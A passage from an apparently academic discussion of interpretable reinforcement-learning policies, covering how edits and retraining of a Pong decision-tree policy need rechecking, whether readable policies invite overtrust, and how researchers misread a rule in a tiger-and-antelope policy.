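For example, a reader of the Pong tree could replace "the opponent's paddle" with "the ball" in every question. The thresholds would still suit the paddle, which lags behind the ball when the ball moves fast, so the edited agent might react too early or too late. Retraining adjusts the thresholds to the new questions, but it may also change parts of the policy the reader had already approved. Someone has to run the policy again after either repair, and also reread it after retraining.

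### Does a readable form invite too much trust?

People may trust a policy because it looks clear, even if they have not understood it. In the driving study, however, people preferred the forms they used faster and more accurately. To test for overconfidence, researchers would have to ask how sure readers are of each answer and compare this with how often they are right, because a comparison with a neural network can't show whether readers are overconfident.

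The planning studies can't settle the question either, because they taught only good strategies, so trusting the advice was always right. Participants in the road trip task trusted it too little, since only half of their look-ups agreed with the strategy. An experiment on excessive trust would have to include some bad rules and count how many people follow them.

There is some reason to expect a readable policy to mislead people less than an explanation of an opaque one. The importance maps for Pong described a network, and they could look sensible while leaving out what mattered. A tree that controls the agent contains everything the agent uses, so the evidence of a fault is at least there to read.

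Readers may still see what they expect in a policy. Xiong and colleagues, for example, described one rule of their tiger-and-antelope policy as chasing the prey, though the rule doesn't use the antelope's height. They misread it even though the policy was short, its features had clear names, and they had built the system that produced it. They would have noticed the difference if they had worked through a single case with the antelope in a corner.
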